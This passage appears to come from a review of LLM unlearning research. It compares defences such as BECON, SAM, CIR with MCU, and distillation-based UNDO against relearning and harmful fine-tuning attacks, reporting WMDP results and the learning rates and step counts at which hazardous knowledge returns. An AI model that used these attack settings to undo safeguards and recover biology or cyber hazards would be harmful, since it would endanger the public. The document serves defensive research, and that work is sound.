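The only direct evidence on the weighting comes from a different problem, in which an attacker fine-tunes a model to comply with harmful requests. Nguyen and colleagues compared their weighted penalty with Booster, an earlier defence that uses nearly the same penalty without weights. Across three fine-tuning tasks, the share of harmful answers went from 14.3% with Booster to 13.1% with the weighted penalty, from 15.88% to 15.93%, and from 9.1% to 8.9%. These differences are too small and mixed to show that weighting fragile examples helps, and they are weak evidence about its effect on a forget set with one fragile hazard.

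### Longer attacks

BECON also tries to make the attacker's loss hard to minimize. Gradient descent must take steps short enough for the direction in which the loss curves most, so it makes slow progress where the loss curves least. BECON therefore widens the gap between the largest and smallest curvature, using estimates of both that take little compute.

In the November 2026 paper, three epochs of relearning lowered NPO's unlearning effectiveness on WMDP biology from 0.74 to 0.49, while NPO with BECON stayed at 0.74. With 60 texts, NPO scored 0.37 and NPO with BECON scored 0.64. Nguyen and colleagues did not test SAM, but Fan and colleagues did. In their experiment, plain NPO also fell to 0.37 after 60 texts, and the score with SAM was 0.45. This suggests that BECON is a stronger defence than SAM, though the two groups used different training settings.

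These attacks are very short, since one epoch over 60 texts at four texts per update is only 15 updates. In BECON's own tests on harmful requests, longer attacks on a Llama-2-7B model were more effective. The share of harmful answers was 1% after 5 epochs, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. Raising the attacker's learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ increased the share from 1% to 34%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

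In February, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had already tested SAM against longer attacks in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They counted the training steps that unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B needed to exceed 60% on WMDP biology. The last row shows a model that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch on filtered data.

| Steps to exceed 60%, by learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
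|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO + SAM | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| Filtered training data | – | – | not within 510 | 126 |

SAM made almost no difference at three of the four learning rates. At the highest rate, the SAM model took 17 more steps to relearn than the NPO model, but the NPO model's results at that rate had a standard deviation of 25 steps over three runs. At 10⁻⁶, which is lower than all four rates, neither model reached 60% within 510 steps. The SAM model ended at 46% and the NPO model at 51%. The two papers are compatible if SAM delays the start of relearning, which Fan and colleagues measured, but doesn't delay full recovery much.

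Using 60% as the target overstates recovery, because Llama scored only 48% before any unlearning and every model had to learn something new to reach 60%. Even the filtered model reached it in 126 steps. That model provides a rough baseline for learning knowledge that is absent rather than hidden, although its architecture and training history are different. At the highest learning rate, NPO with SAM got about halfway to that baseline.

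Rosati and colleagues also doubt the theory behind SAM. A flatter loss lets an attacker take larger steps without the training becoming unstable, so flattening alone may not slow the attacker down. Other methods raise the curvature to make training harder, but an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training with a linear increase in the model's size.

### What relearning restores first

If an attacker trains the model on a text that contains a fact, the model may learn the fact from that text, but an attacker who has the text hardly needs the model. It is more worrying if training on some hazardous texts brings back knowledge from others. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They make the model unlearn a whole forget set, retrain it on 80% of the set and measure its accuracy on the other 20%, which shares as little information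 as possible with the 80%.

Their May 2026 paper explains relearning by the model's internal vectors. Across the forget texts, these vectors vary a great deal in a few directions, the dominant components, and only slightly in the many others, the minor components. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. For a simplified linear model of training, they derive

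share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × number of steps)

where c is a constant and the variance is that of the component. If ten steps reverse 90% of the change in one component, they reverse only about 2% in a component with a hundredth of the variance, which would need a thousand steps to reach 90%.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the mean and the largest components from the vectors before calculating the forget loss. Xiao and colleagues combined MCU with MLP Breaking, a forget loss that makes the outputs of certain layers differ from the originals, and with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradients.

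| WMDP accuracy (%), before / after relearning | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 / 58.8 | 27.3 / 55.8 |
| + MCU | 29.1 / 57.5 | 26.0 / 52.0 |
| + CIR | 22.1 / 29.7 | 20.2 / 37.2 |
| + CIR and MCU | 22.8 / 26.4 | 25.9 / 31.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from CIR, and MCU alone does little. The two together kept biology accuracy near chance after the attack, with an MMLU score of 64.5%, compared with 65.1% for the original Llama-3.1-8B. Xiao and colleagues, who did not test BECON, found that SAM's gains were inconsistent and often came with a loss of general ability, which agrees with the February results.

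These methods still average over the forget texts, but the explanation is relevant to rare hazards. Xiao and colleagues think minor components hold details specific to single texts. If they are right, ordinary unlearning may barely affect the details of a hazard that appears in only one text, even when the forget loss is low.

### Training a new model on the unlearned one's answers

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* starts from the observation that unlearning often removes knowledge from a model's outputs more thoroughly than from its weights. The developer first applies unlearning in the usual way, then trains a second model, starting from random weights, to imitate the first one's outputs. The second model learns the abilities that the first still shows, but not knowledge that never appears in those outputs. This method does not require the developer to train against an attacker's next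 step.

Training a large model from random weights takes a lot of compute, so the paper also proposes a version called UNDO that needs less. It mixes random noise into a copy of the unlearned model's weights and trains the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but requires more training to repair the rest. On language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the compute. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. It uses far more compute than NPO with SAM, which Fan and colleagues ran for only 125 steps on WMDP, but a developer runs it only once, before release.

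The choice between average and worst-case forgetting still matters in the first stage, even though the second stage has no minimax objective. If the unlearned model still answers one hazardous question, and the texts used for imitation bring up that subject, the new model can learn the answer. Distillation removes knowledge that the first model retains but no longer outputs, so any hazardous knowledge it still outputs has to be unlearned before distillation begins.
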